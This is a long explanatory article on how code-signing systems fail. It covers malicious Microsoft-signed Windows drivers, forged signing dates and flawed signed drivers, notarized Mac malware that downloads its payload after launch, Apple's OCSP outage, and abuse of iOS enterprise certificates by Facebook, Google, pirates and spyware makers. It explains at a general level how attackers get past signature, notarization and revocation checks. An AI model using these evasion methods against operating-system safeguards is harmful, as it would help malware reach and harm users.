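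Microsoft responded to these findings in its advisory *ADV230001* on 11 July 2023. Sophos had been the first to report drivers, on 9 February, and Trend Micro and Cisco had later added details. Microsoft said it had suspended the accounts immediately, but it didn't revoke trust in the drivers until the July update, five months after the first report. It also warned that customers would need to scan offline, while Windows wasn't running, to find any of the drivers installed before 2 March. A rootkit that is already running can hide from a scanner on the same system.

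### Old certificates and false dates

The suspensions changed the attackers' behavior. Klopsch, in *Attack tool update impairs Windows computers*, reports that after mid-2023 POORTRY's makers stopped using Microsoft's signature and went back to certificates from other companies. Sophos saw them change signers at least nine times in 17 months. It also linked the tool to five ransomware families in the year before its 2024 report, so the makers were still operating after they lost access to the portal.

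They could do this because Windows still accepted cross-signed drivers if the certificate dated from before 29 July 2015. Many such certificates had leaked. Because an expired certificate should not be able to make new signatures, attackers forged the signing date to fall within the period when the certificate was valid. Talos, Cisco's security research group, described this abuse in July 2023. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious Microsoft Drivers Could Number in the Thousands* quotes Talos's finding that several groups had used the exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without sending any to Microsoft.

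Spies, like ransomware gangs, have used old certificates. Particle.news' *Kaspersky*, a summary of research by the Russian security company of that name, describes a rootkit found on government networks in Southeast and East Asia in 2025. Its certificate had belonged to a Chinese company and was valid from 2012 to 2015. Kaspersky attributed the attacks to a group called Mustang Panda.

Revoking a leaked certificate did not always help. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe* found that Windows would load a malicious driver even after its certificate had been revoked. A driver may start before the computer has a network connection, so the kernel cannot rely on checking the certificate's current status with the certificate authority. Instead, it uses revocation lists that Microsoft distributes with Windows updates, which may not include every certificate that an authority has revoked.

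### Honest drivers with exploitable flaws

Attackers can avoid needing their own signature by installing another company's genuine signed driver that has a known flaw, then using the flaw to make the driver do what they want in the kernel. Ransomware groups have done this with a graphics card utility's driver and with the anti-cheat driver from the video game Genshin Impact. An early version of the tool that became POORTRY used a flawed driver from the antivirus company Avast. In these cases the signature is accurate, because the file is genuine and the named company made it. Microsoft may even have tested it.

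Windows deals with these drivers through its vulnerable-driver blocklist. Microsoft can block a single file by its hash, every file signed with a certificate, or only the files signed with that certificate that also match a given name or version. It learns about most of these drivers from others. Microsoft (2021) announced a reporting center where researchers could submit suspect drivers, but as Sophos points out, the company does not search for flaws in the millions of old drivers. Blocking a flawed driver also breaks the legitimate product that depends on it.

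For about three years, many Windows 10 machines received no new entries to Microsoft's list of blocked drivers. In 2022, the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann found that machines with memory integrity turned on still had a list from 2019, so they loaded drivers that Microsoft's published list was supposed to block. Microsoft acknowledged that the list had not been kept in sync across versions of Windows and released a fix that October.

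Even an up-to-date blocklist has gaps. Check Point Research investigated attacks that used Truesight, a driver from a legitimate security product. Versions before 3.4.0 had a known flaw, and the attackers chose version 2.0.2 because it had the flaw but was not on the blocklist. They also made more than 2,500 variants with different hashes, all with valid signatures. This is possible because a few fields in the file, including the space that holds the signature itself, can change without invalidating a Windows signature. A blocklist that relies on hashes of whole files can therefore miss a copy that behaves identically.

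NVD's *CVE-2025-59033*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, states that Windows may fail to block drivers that its blocklist identifies by certificate plus file name or version, even with memory integrity on. Microsoft disputes this and says that it designed the blocklist for use with memory integrity.

### An error in the check itself

Some Windows machines, including those in the restricted S Mode, run only approved programs. In November 2026, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious flaws in widely used software, showed that changing a single bit could get an untrusted program past Windows' signature rules. The flaw affected ordinary programs, not drivers.

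Forshaw (2026), in *VirtualBox Process Hardening on Windows 2026 Edition*, traced the flaw to the .NET Framework, Microsoft's system for running programs written in C# and related languages. The framework normally uses Windows to load a file as a program, which triggers the signature check. If Windows rejected the file as an invalid program, version 4 of the framework read it as plain data and ran it anyway. The changed bit made Windows reject the file, but the framework did not need that bit. A second check should have caught this, but it contained a logic error. Janus, an Android flaw, also arose because two components read the same file differently.

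The Hacker News' *Google Researcher Shows How a Single Bit Change in .NET Files Bypassed* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on 13 October and knew of no attacks that had used it. To exploit it, an attacker would already have needed to be running code on the machine and to find a program that would load the file. However, the fix left one route open. Forshaw had also run his test code inside a protected process, which Windows shields even from administrators, and he expects that method to still work.

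### What the April 2026 policy would do about errdev.sys

A backdoor found in November 2026 is a test of Microsoft's new driver policy, which blocks cross-signed drivers unless they are on an allow list. Rogue Authority's *Phoning home from the kernel* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude carried out and wrote, describes a driver called errdev.sys. The driver receives commands from a server, lists the programs running on the machine and can insert the attacker's code into any of them. It also erases its name from Windows' list of loaded drivers and prevents users from deleting its settings.

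Someone built errdev.sys in June 2026 and signed it with a Chinese company's certificate that had expired in December 2016. The file appears to rely on the old exception for certificates issued before the 2015 cut-off. Rogue Authority did not test which versions of Windows would load it, but the published rules suggest which ones would.

A machine that already enforces the April policy should refuse the driver, which is unlikely to be on the allow list. On a machine still in evaluation mode, errdev.sys would load at every startup and so keep postponing enforcement. Windows 10 and older releases of Windows 11 do not have the policy. The driver's developer built it two months after the policy arrived, presumably expecting that many machines would still accept it.

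The policy would not have stopped Netfilter, FiveSys or the Microsoft-signed versions of POORTRY, because all of them came through the portal. It offers limited help against flawed drivers, because many of them have Microsoft's signature and Microsoft would put an old cross-signed driver with many honest users on the allow list.

### Whether administrator rights make the signature unimportant

In 2021, 2022 and 2023, Microsoft said in its defense that the attackers already had administrator rights when they installed these drivers, although in the Netfilter case they could also have persuaded the user to install the driver for them. This is a fair point about severity, because none of the drivers let an outsider into a computer, and an intruder with administrator rights can already read most files and install other malware.

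This argument is much less convincing as a defense of the signing system. Windows lets only administrators install drivers, so an attacker needs administrator rights, or a user who has them, to install a malicious one. If the signature requirement is not meant to stop attackers with those rights, it can do little except protect people who install a bad driver by mistake. Microsoft evidently expects the requirement to do more, since it designed the April 2026 policy so that malware with administrator rights could not turn the policy off.

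Kernel access also lets intruders disable security products, which protect themselves against administrators. Ransomware gangs usually want those products out of the way before they start encrypting files. Sophos found a list naming 186 programs that one version of the tool may have been meant to shut down. Judging by prices on the underground market, the signing rules do seem to make kernel access harder to get, and Sophos considers getting a malicious driver signed much more difficult than writing one.

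Other defenses can still stop an attack when a malicious driver passes the signature check. During an attack in August 2023, Sophos' software blocked a POORTRY driver because it recognized the stolen certificate. Within 30 seconds, the attackers tried another copy with a different company's signature, and the defenders stopped them by disconnecting the machine from the network.

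## How Apple scans Mac software before distribution

Microsoft scans drivers for malware before it signs them. Apple runs a similar scan, called notarization, on ordinary Mac programs, including those that developers distribute from their own websites. Criminals have repeatedly got malware through notarization, in recent cases by submitting an app that downloads the harmful code only after the user opens it.

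Apple introduced the requirement in stages. In 2012 it released Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded software. Gatekeeper at first checked for a Developer ID, the certificate Apple issues to developers who distribute Mac software outside its store, but Apple did not require anyone to inspect the app. Apple added notarization in 2018, initially as an option.

According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, macOS 10.14.5 required notarization in 2019 for software signed with a new Developer ID certificate. Later that year, macOS 10.15 extended the rule to all Developer ID software built after 1 June 2019. Apple still let some faulty submissions through with a warning. These warnings would become errors on 3 February 2020, according to an Apple notice reproduced in the Free Pascal wiki's *Notarization for macOS 10.14.5+*.

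### From the developer's build to Apple's ticket

Apple's 2019 conference talk *All About Notarization* explains the procedure with a sample app called Watching Grass Grow. The app contains a helper program, a code library and an update framework with a small updater program inside it. The developer signs from the inside out, starting with the updater, then the framework and the other parts, and finally the whole app. The signatures need trusted timestamps. Apple rejects the submission if the developer leaves any code unsigned.

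The developer must also turn on the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions that make it harder for an attacker to inject code into the running app. macOS then refuses to execute memory that does not match the app's signature, and the app can load only libraries signed by the same developer or by Apple. The restrictions also block debuggers and certain settings that could make the app load someone else's code.

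Developers can switch off individual restrictions in the hardened runtime by declaring exceptions called entitlements. Some apps need them because they generate machine code while running or load plug-ins from other companies. The notary service accepts most of these exceptions. The hardened runtime protects an honest app from outsiders, but even without exceptions it offers little protection when the app's developer is the attacker.

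Next, the developer uploads a copy to Apple, where an automated system scans it for malicious content and checks the signatures. In the service's first year, Apple answered 99% of submissions within 15 minutes. Apple says this process is separate from App Review, which decides which apps may enter its store. Notarization of iPhone apps in the EU, however, does include human review.

If the scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket and publishes it online. The developer can also attach the ticket to the app, which Apple calls stapling, so that Gatekeeper can find it without an internet connection. The developer then distributes the app as before.

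### From the download to the first launch

When a user downloads the app, the browser adds a quarantine mark, a label that macOS stores with the file and that triggers the Gatekeeper check. According to Red Canary, a security company, programs opt in to marking the files they create, and a standard command can delete the mark. Gatekeeper therefore does not check a file if the program that downloaded it never marked it or if someone has removed the mark.

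According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, Gatekeeper verifies that an app comes from an identified developer, has been notarized by Apple and has not been altered. Gatekeeper looks for both the stapled ticket and the online one, and compares the ticket with the app's contents. It then asks the user to confirm the first launch. Sometimes it runs the app from a random, read-only location to stop it from automatically loading a malicious plug-in placed beside it.

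macOS has a separate malware scanner, XProtect, which compares programs with descriptions of known malware. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does Sonoma check an app before launch?* (2024) includes an XProtect scan among the launch checks for a notarized app. The site's later findings, summarized in The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper*, an index of its articles, were different for macOS Tahoe, the 2025 release. Tahoe did not run XProtect on downloaded apps that Apple had notarized. On those Macs, the scan at Apple may be the only search for known malware before such an app first runs.

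### Making the refusal harder to override

Users can still open an app that Apple has not notarized, unless their employer's device management prevents it. For years they could Control-click the app, choose Open and confirm. Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia in 2024, so users now have to try to open the app, go to Privacy & Security in System Settings, choose to open it anyway, confirm again and enter their password.

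Michael Tsai, a Mac developer, collected reactions on his blog in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (2024). The journalist Jason Snell thought Apple had gone much too far. The writer John Gruber asked where all the malware was that relied on Control-clicking. Later that month, researchers described one example, Cthulhu Stealer, which posed as popular software and depended on users dismissing Gatekeeper's warning. Tsai doubted that extra steps would help someone already fooled by a fake app. Extra steps may give some users time to reconsider, but they make no difference when the malware is notarized.

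Honest developers sometimes run into the warning even after notarization. In *Malware warnings on properly notarized apps*, a late 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who had spent days on the problem reported that Apple's tools accepted his app's signature and ticket, but macOS still showed his testers a warning that Apple could not verify the app was free of malware. An Apple engineer said the most common cause was a problem with library validation, the hardened runtime's restriction on which libraries an app can load.

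### What the scan can and cannot see

Apple scans the files in the submission and keeps a record of what it approved. The scan can detect known malware and missing signatures, but it is less reliable at detecting new malware and code that the author has encrypted or disguised. It cannot inspect code that the app will download later, because that code isn't in the submission and may not have been written yet.

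Many legitimate apps download updates, so Apple would also flag them if it treated downloading as suspicious. An attacker can also keep a harmless file on the server during the scan and replace it afterwards. The hardened runtime does not prevent this, because it restricts what runs inside the app's own process, and the app can start the downloaded code as a separate program.

### Shlayer, August 2020

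On 28 August 2020, Twitter user Peter Dantini noticed that homebrew.sh, a site whose name resembled that of the popular developer tool Homebrew, was pushing fake Adobe Flash Player updates. macOS normally blocked such downloads, but it allowed these. In *Apple Approved Malware*, Wardle (2020) confirmed that Apple had notarized them. He identified them as Shlayer, then perhaps the most common malware on Macs, and believed they were the first malicious code to pass notarization.

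Apple had received the whole program, with the harmful part hidden in an image file. When the user opened the installer, it skipped the first 1,380 bytes of the image, decrypted the rest with a password stored in its own code, and ran the result, a program called Bundlore that displays unwanted advertising. A more thorough scan could have found Bundlore, since Apple had both the encrypted code and the password.

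Apple revoked the developers' certificates the same day, and the installers stopped working. Wardle doesn't say when Apple had notarized them, so it is unclear how long they had been circulating. But by 30 August, the site was distributing a nearly identical installer that Apple had also notarized. It had been signed under another developer's name on the afternoon of 28 August.

*Notarized Mac Malware* (Tsai, 2020) quotes Howard Oakley, who runs The Eclectic Light Company. Oakley pointed out that security experts had long considered the Shlayer malware hard to catch with scans for known patterns, because its makers changed it so often. He and others had assumed that Apple followed its quick scan with a slower, more thorough analysis. Cedric Owens, a security tester, said he had got his own attack tools notarized the year before and reported it to Apple.

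### MacSync, December 2025

MacSync is an infostealer, a program that steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. Its operators had mostly persuaded victims to drag a script into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, or paste a command there. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025), a report for the Mac security company Jamf, describes a version that required neither step. It arrived as a notarized app posing as the installer for a messaging program.

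After the user opened the app, it checked for an internet connection and downloaded a script from the attackers' server. It removed any quarantine mark from the script, confirmed that the file was the expected type, ran it and deleted it. Earlier versions of MacSync had used the same script. Apple had scanned only the downloader, which came in a disk image padded to 25.5 megabytes with unrelated PDF documents.

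Antivirus products did not do much better. Some samples triggered only one engine on VirusTotal, while others triggered up to thirteen. Apple had not revoked any of the files when Xhaflaire examined them. It revoked the certificate after Jamf reported the developer account, but it is unclear from the report how long the app had been in use by then.

### CrashStealer, 2026

Jamf found an unfinished infostealer on VirusTotal in early May 2026, and criminals were using it by early July. In *CrashStealer*, Xhaflaire (2026) traced it to a notarized app called Werkbit. The attackers' website gave the installer only to visitors with a meeting PIN, which probably kept it from some researchers.

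Werkbit fetched a command from the code-sharing site GitHub and used it to download and run a script. The script downloaded CrashStealer, cleared its quarantine mark and replaced its signature with an ad hoc one, which names no developer but still lets code run on Apple's processors. CrashStealer imitated Apple's crash reporter and displayed a fake password prompt until the victim entered the correct password. It then unlocked the Mac's store of saved passwords and searched for about 80 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and 14 password managers.

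The attackers registered Werkbit's domain in late June, at about the time they built the app, and Jamf published its findings on 13 July, so the notarized app probably circulated for two or three weeks at most before the public warning. Jamf reported the developer account to Apple, but Xhaflaire doesn't say whether Apple revoked the certificate.

Revocation could stop Werkbit from infecting more Macs, but it would do little for Macs that already had CrashStealer. CrashStealer's ad hoc signature has no certificate for Apple to revoke. The malware also re-signs the copy it leaves on the machine, which changes the file's hash but not its code. Apple would need XProtect or another detection method to find and remove it.

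Both recent installers told users to right-click the app and choose Open, the old way to bypass Gatekeeper, although neither app needed it. Xhaflaire thinks CrashStealer's instruction mainly served to persuade people to run the app.

### The outage of November 2020

macOS uses separate online checks for notarization and certificate revocation. According to Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, macOS checks an app's notarization at the first launch and stores the result permanently, but it may check at any launch whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. The revocation check uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to ask a certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid.

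On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, apps on Macs around the world were slow to open or would not open at all. Disconnecting from the internet fixed the problem. Johnson used a firewall to trace it to Apple's OCSP server. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reports that the problem lasted several hours.

Apple had designed Macs to skip the check and open the app if they could not reach the server. That day the server was reachable but extremely slow, so Macs kept waiting for an answer. In *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), Tsai records Apple's explanation that a server misconfiguration had prevented Macs from storing earlier answers, and that a separate fault in its delivery network had added to the delay. Johnson found that Apple then appeared to extend how long Macs stored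 answers from five minutes to half a day, which reduced the number of checks but meant that a Mac could take longer to detect a revocation.

The online check had replaced an older method, which Oakley believed was a local list of revoked certificates that Apple updated every couple of weeks. Macs could now block revoked software within minutes, but Apple's mistakes could spread just as quickly. A few weeks before the outage, Apple had temporarily revoked an HP certificate, and HP's printing software stopped working on many Macs.

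### What the checks revealed about users

The outage drew attention to what Macs were sending Apple. Paul (2020) wrote that macOS sent a hash of every program as the user ran it, which amounted to a log of the user's activity. Jacopo Jannone examined the traffic and found that the request identified the developer's certificate instead of the app. But the certificate can sometimes reveal the app. The digital rights group EFF observed that a request about Adobe's certificate could refer to many programs, but one about the Tor Project's almost certainly meant that someone had opened Tor Browser, which people use to hide their online activity.

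The requests were also unencrypted, so an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could read them. Jannone explained that OCSP often works this way because an encrypted connection needs its own certificate, and checking that certificate could require another encrypted connection, and so on. Tsai thought Apple should be able to do better because it controlled both ends.

Apple said it had never combined data from the checks with information about users or their devices. It stopped logging IP addresses and promised three changes within a year: encryption, better protection against server failures and a setting to turn the checks off. EFF accepted that Apple could not simply suspend the checks in the meantime, because the checks stopped malware whose certificates Apple had revoked. By June 2022, Apple had introduced an encrypted service, but *Apple Reneged on OCSP Privacy* (2022)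 reports that the setting was still missing, even from the test version of the next macOS.

### Whether notarization is "security theater"

In 2019, Johnson argued that notarization was security theater, a display that would not stop serious attackers, and predicted an attack much like MacSync's. He pointed this out in December 2025 and also complained that many of Apple's protections punished users and honest developers while leaving large gaps for malware.

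A week later, Johnson partly changed his mind. *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025) quotes his suggestion that Apple might have had a narrower purpose, to prevent attacks like XcodeGhost. In that 2015 attack, altered copies of Apple's development software secretly added malware to the apps built with them. Those developers had no reason to hide anything from Apple, so a scan for known malware had a better chance of catching it. Johnson wished Apple had explained this from the start. Its engineers had come close in 2019, when the first benefit they listed was protection against accidentally shipping a malicious component, though they didn't mention XcodeGhost.

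The other arguments for notarization concern what happens after malware gets through. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* gives notarization two purposes, to keep malware from launching even once and to help block it quickly when it does appear. Notarization failed to keep Shlayer, MacSync and CrashStealer from launching, and its record on helping to block malware quickly is mixed.

Notarization ties each app to a developer account and gives Apple a copy. If a thief steals a developer's signing key, the developer can check Apple's records for releases it did not make. Apple can then withdraw the tickets for those versions and leave the genuine ones working. Revoking the whole certificate would block both, as happened to HP's customers. This did not matter much with Shlayer and MacSync, where Apple could revoke whole certificates because the developer accounts had been used to distribute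 malware.

Tsai suggested in 2020 that the archive of submissions might be more useful than the initial scan, because Apple could search it for related malware and disable any it found. That is plausible, but the new Shlayer installer was almost identical to the old one and still worked two days after the first revocations. Apple either had not searched the archive for related malware or had searched and missed the installer.

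Notarization also makes more work for attackers, who need a new developer account each time Apple revokes one. The Shlayer group seems to have had a spare ready. But MacSync's operators relied on awkward tricks with Terminal for months before they switched to a notarized app, which suggests that getting an app notarized took at least some effort.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well notarization catches malware. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization*, an index of the site's articles, includes an April 2026 warning that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised", but gives no percentage. A useful estimate would need the share of Mac malware that has notarization tickets and the number of malicious submissions that Apple rejects. Without the second figure, outsiders can see the malware that Apple notarized but very little of what it blocked.

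### What XProtect added in 2026

In August 2026, Apple added a defense that can work after malware has started running. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) describes a new file of rules in XProtect version 5354 that protects the data folders of eight apps often targeted by infostealers and impostors: the browsers Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox, the chat program Discord, and the cryptocurrency wallets Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi. For each folder, Apple lists the developer and code identities of the programs that may open it. macOS can block other programs by default, though users can change this in their settings.

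XProtect already had a service that monitored programs for suspicious behavior, such as opening a browser's data folder. But the service only recorded this behavior and reported it to Apple, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Silently updated security data files in Tahoe* (2025). The new rules allow macOS to block access.

These rules are also stricter about signatures than Gatekeeper is. A notarized app from an unknown developer can pass Gatekeeper, but it cannot open Firefox's folder unless its identity is on Firefox's list. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) calls this an implicit admission of notarization's limits. CrashStealer's ad hoc signature would not match any listed developer, so the rules should keep it out of the protected folders, although it could still try to steal data stored elsewhere.

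The Eclectic Light Company expected the protection to work only on macOS 27, which does not run on Intel Macs. An early user of macOS 27, quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder.

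## Apple's enterprise certificates and apps outside the App Store

Mac users can choose to open an app that Apple has not notarized, but iPhones have no such override. iOS runs another company's code only if Apple has authorized it. Most apps come from the App Store, where Apple reviews each one, although EU law now requires Apple to allow other stores in the EU. Apple also lets organizations install their own apps on employees' phones without review, and lets developers test unfinished apps on a limited number of devices. Facebook, Google, software pirates and thieves have used these two routes to put unreviewed apps on ordinary people's phones.

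### What a provisioning profile contains

Outside the App Store, Apple gives its authorization in a provisioning profile, a file that Apple signs and the developer usually places inside the app. According to Apple's *TN3125*, a technical note for developers, a profile sets five conditions:

- who may sign the app, given as a list of developers' certificates
- which app the profile covers, or which group of apps whose identifiers begin the same way
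- where the app may run, either on a list of particular devices or on all devices
- when the permission ends, typically within a year
- which special capabilities, called entitlements, the app may use

When the user opens the app, the phone checks Apple's signature on the profile and then checks that the app meets the profile's conditions. Suppose a profile lists two testers' phones, and one tester sends the app to a friend. The app is intact and the developer's certificate is valid, but the friend's phone won't run it because that phone isn't on the list. The friend can't add the phone to the list, because changing the profile would invalidate Apple's signature.

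Apps from the App Store have no profile. Apple checks the developer's signature and profile when the developer submits the app, then re-signs the app, so the phone does not have to repeat those checks.

### How the routes differ

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Walled Garden*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, compare the ways of distributing an iPhone app. The main three differ as follows:

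| Route | Intended users | Apple's review of the app | Devices | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | The public | Yes | Any | $99 |
| Ad hoc | Testers | No | Up to 100 registered per year | $99 |
| Enterprise | Employees | No | Any | $299 |

Apple also runs a testing service, TestFlight, where it reviews apps less strictly than it does for the App Store. TestFlight allows up to 10,000 testers, and each test version expires after 90 days.

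An enterprise profile is valid on every iPhone, and only the organization's contract with Apple limits the app to employees. Unless the employer's device management software installed the app, the user must approve the profile in Settings. At the first launch, the phone must also receive confirmation from Apple that the app may run, but Apple gives this confirmation without having reviewed what the app does.

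### Facebook Research

In 2013 Facebook began offering Onavo Protect, a VPN app that sent a phone's internet traffic through Facebook's servers. Facebook used it to learn how people used competitors' products. Apple forced the app out of its store in 2018, but by then Facebook had a similar app that had never been in the store.

MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* reports that Facebook had been paying people $20 a month since 2016 to install this app, called Facebook Research. The participants were between 13 and 35 years old. According to TechRadar, Facebook recruited them through Applause, BetaBound and uTest, three services that normally find testers for unfinished software. Facebook signed the app with its enterprise certificate so that participants could install it without the App Store.

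A VPN operator can see which sites a phone contacts and when, but encryption usually hides the content of the traffic. According to EFF, Facebook got around this by having participants add a root certificate to their phones, much as the Netfilter and FiveSys rootkits added one to Windows machines. Facebook could then pose as a participant's bank, for example, and decrypt and read the traffic before passing it on, without the phone or the bank's server detecting it.

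EFF was describing what the certificate made possible, and Facebook may have done less. But Applause told participants on the sign-up page it ran that its client would sometimes collect information "even where the app uses encryption". According to Threatpost, the data Facebook obtained included app use, browsing history and screenshots of Amazon orders.

The news site TechCrunch exposed the program on 29 January 2019. Facebook said it had not broken Apple's rules. Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate the next day, calling the app "a clear breach of their agreement with Apple".

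Facebook's employees could then no longer open the company's internal apps. TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) mentions apps for arranging transport, testing new software and ordering lunch. They all stopped working at once because Facebook had signed them with the same certificate as Facebook Research.

The public versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger kept working because they came from the App Store. But employees could not run the test versions, so the revocation delayed work on future releases. Facebook Research remained available on Android.

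### Google's Screenwise Meter

TechCrunch reported a similar Google app on 30 January. Kelleher (2019), in *Google Acts After Apple Slaps Facebook for Data Collection*, dates the program, Screenwise, to 2012. Participants received gift cards for letting Google monitor how they used their phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Pulled Google Certificate in App Spat* adds that children as young as 13 could take part if they belonged to a participating family group.

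Google's iPhone app, Screenwise Meter, was less intrusive than Facebook's. Users could pause the monitoring, and Santa Clara University notes that the app did not seek root access. MacRumors judged Google more open about what it collected. But Google broke the same rule by signing the app with its enterprise certificate and giving it to the public. Google disabled the app the day the report came out and said "this was a mistake, and we apologize".

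Apple revoked Google's certificate anyway, on 31 January. MacRumors' *Apple Shuts Down All of Google's Internal Apps for Abusing Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reports that test versions of Gmail, Google Maps and Hangouts stopped working, along with employees' transport and café apps. Apple said it was working with Google to reinstate the certificate "very quickly".

Both companies had their certificates back by the end of that day, according to *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019). Facebook had been without its internal apps for less than two days, and Google for less than one.

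### Apple's power over other companies' software

Revocation can work quickly. Apple revoked Facebook's certificate within about a day of the first report, which blocked Facebook Research without participants having to do anything. But the app had been in use since 2016, and Apple acted only after journalists exposed it. Revoking Google's certificate did little to protect users, since Google had already disabled Screenwise Meter. It was mainly a punishment, and perhaps a warning to other companies.

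The revocations also showed that one company could switch off another's internal software. EFF agreed that Facebook and Google had broken Apple's terms, but objected to Apple's power over what people could install. It argued that the right answer to a technology giant's bad behavior "is not unilateral action by another tech giant like Apple". EFF wanted legislatures to limit how companies could use people's data, and defended people's right to install the apps and root certificates they chose.

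In February 2019, three US senators sent letters demanding answers from Facebook and calling on Apple and Google to better protect customers from intrusive monitoring, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal, & Markey Demand Answers on Facebook's Monitoring of Teens* (2019), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

EFF's objection has merit because Apple both wrote the rule and enforced it. Apple did not explain at the time why it had restored the certificates so soon. MacRumors had expected Apple to relent because the two companies were so large, so a small company in the same position might have waited much longer. But Facebook had accepted the contract it broke, and Apple stopped the app long before any new law could have.

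Apple's revocation was also harsher than Microsoft's 2026 account suspensions because it disabled software that employees were already using. The suspensions delayed new drivers but left existing ones working.

### Pirate app stores

Revocation hurt Facebook and Google because so much of their other software depended on the same certificate, but pirates had much less to lose. Reuters' *Software pirates use Apple tech to put hacked apps on iPhones* (2019) describes how four unofficial stores (TutuApp, Panda Helper, AppValley and TweakBox) used enterprise certificates to distribute altered versions of popular apps. TutuApp gave away Minecraft, which cost $6.99 in the App Store, and AppValley had a version of Spotify without advertisements.

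The stores charged $13 or more a year for a "VIP" service they promoted as more stable. Nobody knows how many people paid, but the four stores had more than 600,000 Twitter followers combined.

The pirates had certificates in the names of legitimate businesses, and several had impersonated a subsidiary of the phone company China Mobile. Reuters could not establish how they got the certificates. After Reuters contacted Apple, some of the pirates lost their access, but they were back within days using different certificates. Apple said it would require a code as well as a password to log in to developer accounts. That makes it harder to take over a real company's account but does not stop someone from opening a new one under a false identity.

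### Spyware and stolen wallets

In April 2019, the security company Lookout described iPhone spyware called Assistenza SIM. According to Lookout's *Phishing Sites Distributing IOS & Android Surveillanceware*, the spyware's makers set up websites imitating Italian and Turkmen mobile phone companies. The app posed as a customer support tool and told users to keep it installed and stay on Wi-Fi so that an operator could contact them. It could copy contacts, photos, videos and the phone's location, and record sound on command from the people running it.

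The app collected the data through functions that Apple provides to all developers, without exploiting any flaw in iOS. Its enterprise certificate pointed investigators toward Connexxa, an Italian company that also had links to the Android version of the spyware, but Apple's checks had not prevented the company from using the certificate for spying. After Lookout shared its findings, Apple revoked the certificate, which blocked new installations and stopped existing copies from running.

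The Android version, Exodus, was already at the center of an Italian scandal. SecurityWeek's *iOS Version of Exodus Spyware Discovered in an Escalating Italian Spy Scandal* (2019) reports that prosecutors across Italy had used it. One prosecutor's office found that it was sending intercepted data to Amazon's cloud service, although Italian law required the data to go to the office's own server.

Kaspersky (2025) found more recent abuse of enterprise provisioning in SparkKitty, malware that steals photos. One version came inside an altered TikTok app, downloaded from a web page that crudely imitated the App Store. The app's provisioning profile named a petrochemical company, SINOPEC SABIC Tianjin Petrochemical, and was valid on all devices for a year from 20 January 2025. Kaspersky does not explain how the attackers obtained the profile.

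The altered TikTok asked for access to the photo gallery every time it opened, then uploaded every picture it could reach. Kaspersky believes the attackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency. Some people keep a screenshot of their crypto wallet's recovery phrase, a list of words that lets anyone who has it take the money.

SparkKitty also got past Apple's review and into the App Store, inside a cryptocurrency app that Apple removed after Kaspersky reported it.

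A campaign that Kaspersky discovered in March 2026 combined the two routes. *FakeWallet crypto stealer spreading through iOS apps in the App Store* (Kaspersky, 2026) describes 26 apps that imitated wallets such as MetaMask, Coinbase and Ledger. Almost all were in the Chinese App Store, where many of the genuine wallets were unavailable. The apps contained a game, a calculator or a task planner to make them look legitimate. Opening one took the user to a web page that resembled the App Store and offered an infected wallet.

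The user had to install a profile before the infected wallet would run. When the wallet displayed or requested the recovery phrase, it sent the words to the attackers. Ledger keeps its keys on a separate offline device, so the fake Ledger app displayed a false security check that asked for the phrase.

The makers of MacSync and CrashStealer got past Mac notarization in much the same way. Kaspersky (2026) attributed the wallet campaign to SparkKitty's makers with moderate confidence and said it had been active since at least the fall of 2025.

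### Apple's present rules for enterprise members

Apple now accepts only organizations with at least 100 employees into the enterprise program. The applicant must be a legal entity with a public website and a D-U-N-S number (a business identifier issued by the data company Dun & Bradstreet). The applicant must also have systems to ensure that only employees can download its apps.

Apple interviews applicants and asks why the App Store, TestFlight or ad hoc distribution would not meet their needs. It continues to evaluate members after admitting them and verifies each organization again at renewal. Apple can reject an application at its sole discretion.

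When an organization leaves the program, its software keeps running for 90 days after the membership expires. The organization can move to the ordinary developer program, but Apple provides no way to transfer an existing app or its data. It must rebuild the app, and employees must install it as a new one.

These rules would exclude a shell company with no staff, but they would not have excluded Facebook or Google, which had thousands of employees and needed internal apps. Interviewing a real company also cannot prevent someone from later stealing its certificate, so Apple still has to watch how members use their certificates.

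Liu and colleagues say that abuse of enterprise certificates was once common, but that Apple now regulates them tightly and revokes them more often. SparkKitty shows that the abuse still happens. Some users also keep revoked apps running by changing their phone's network settings to block Apple's certificate servers. This works because iPhones, like Macs, do not treat a certificate as revoked when those servers don't respond.

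### The gray market in per-device signing

As Apple tightened control of enterprise certificates, sellers turned to ad hoc distribution. Liu and colleagues studied this market in China, where a single seller often supplies the certificate, the signing tool and the apps.

A customer finds a seller on social media and buys a prepaid code. The customer then enters the code and the phone's unique identifier on a "signing site". A supplier behind the site adds the phone to a developer account, using Apple's interface for automating such tasks, and returns a certificate and a profile for that phone. The customer also gets a tool that downloads unsigned apps and signs them on the phone.

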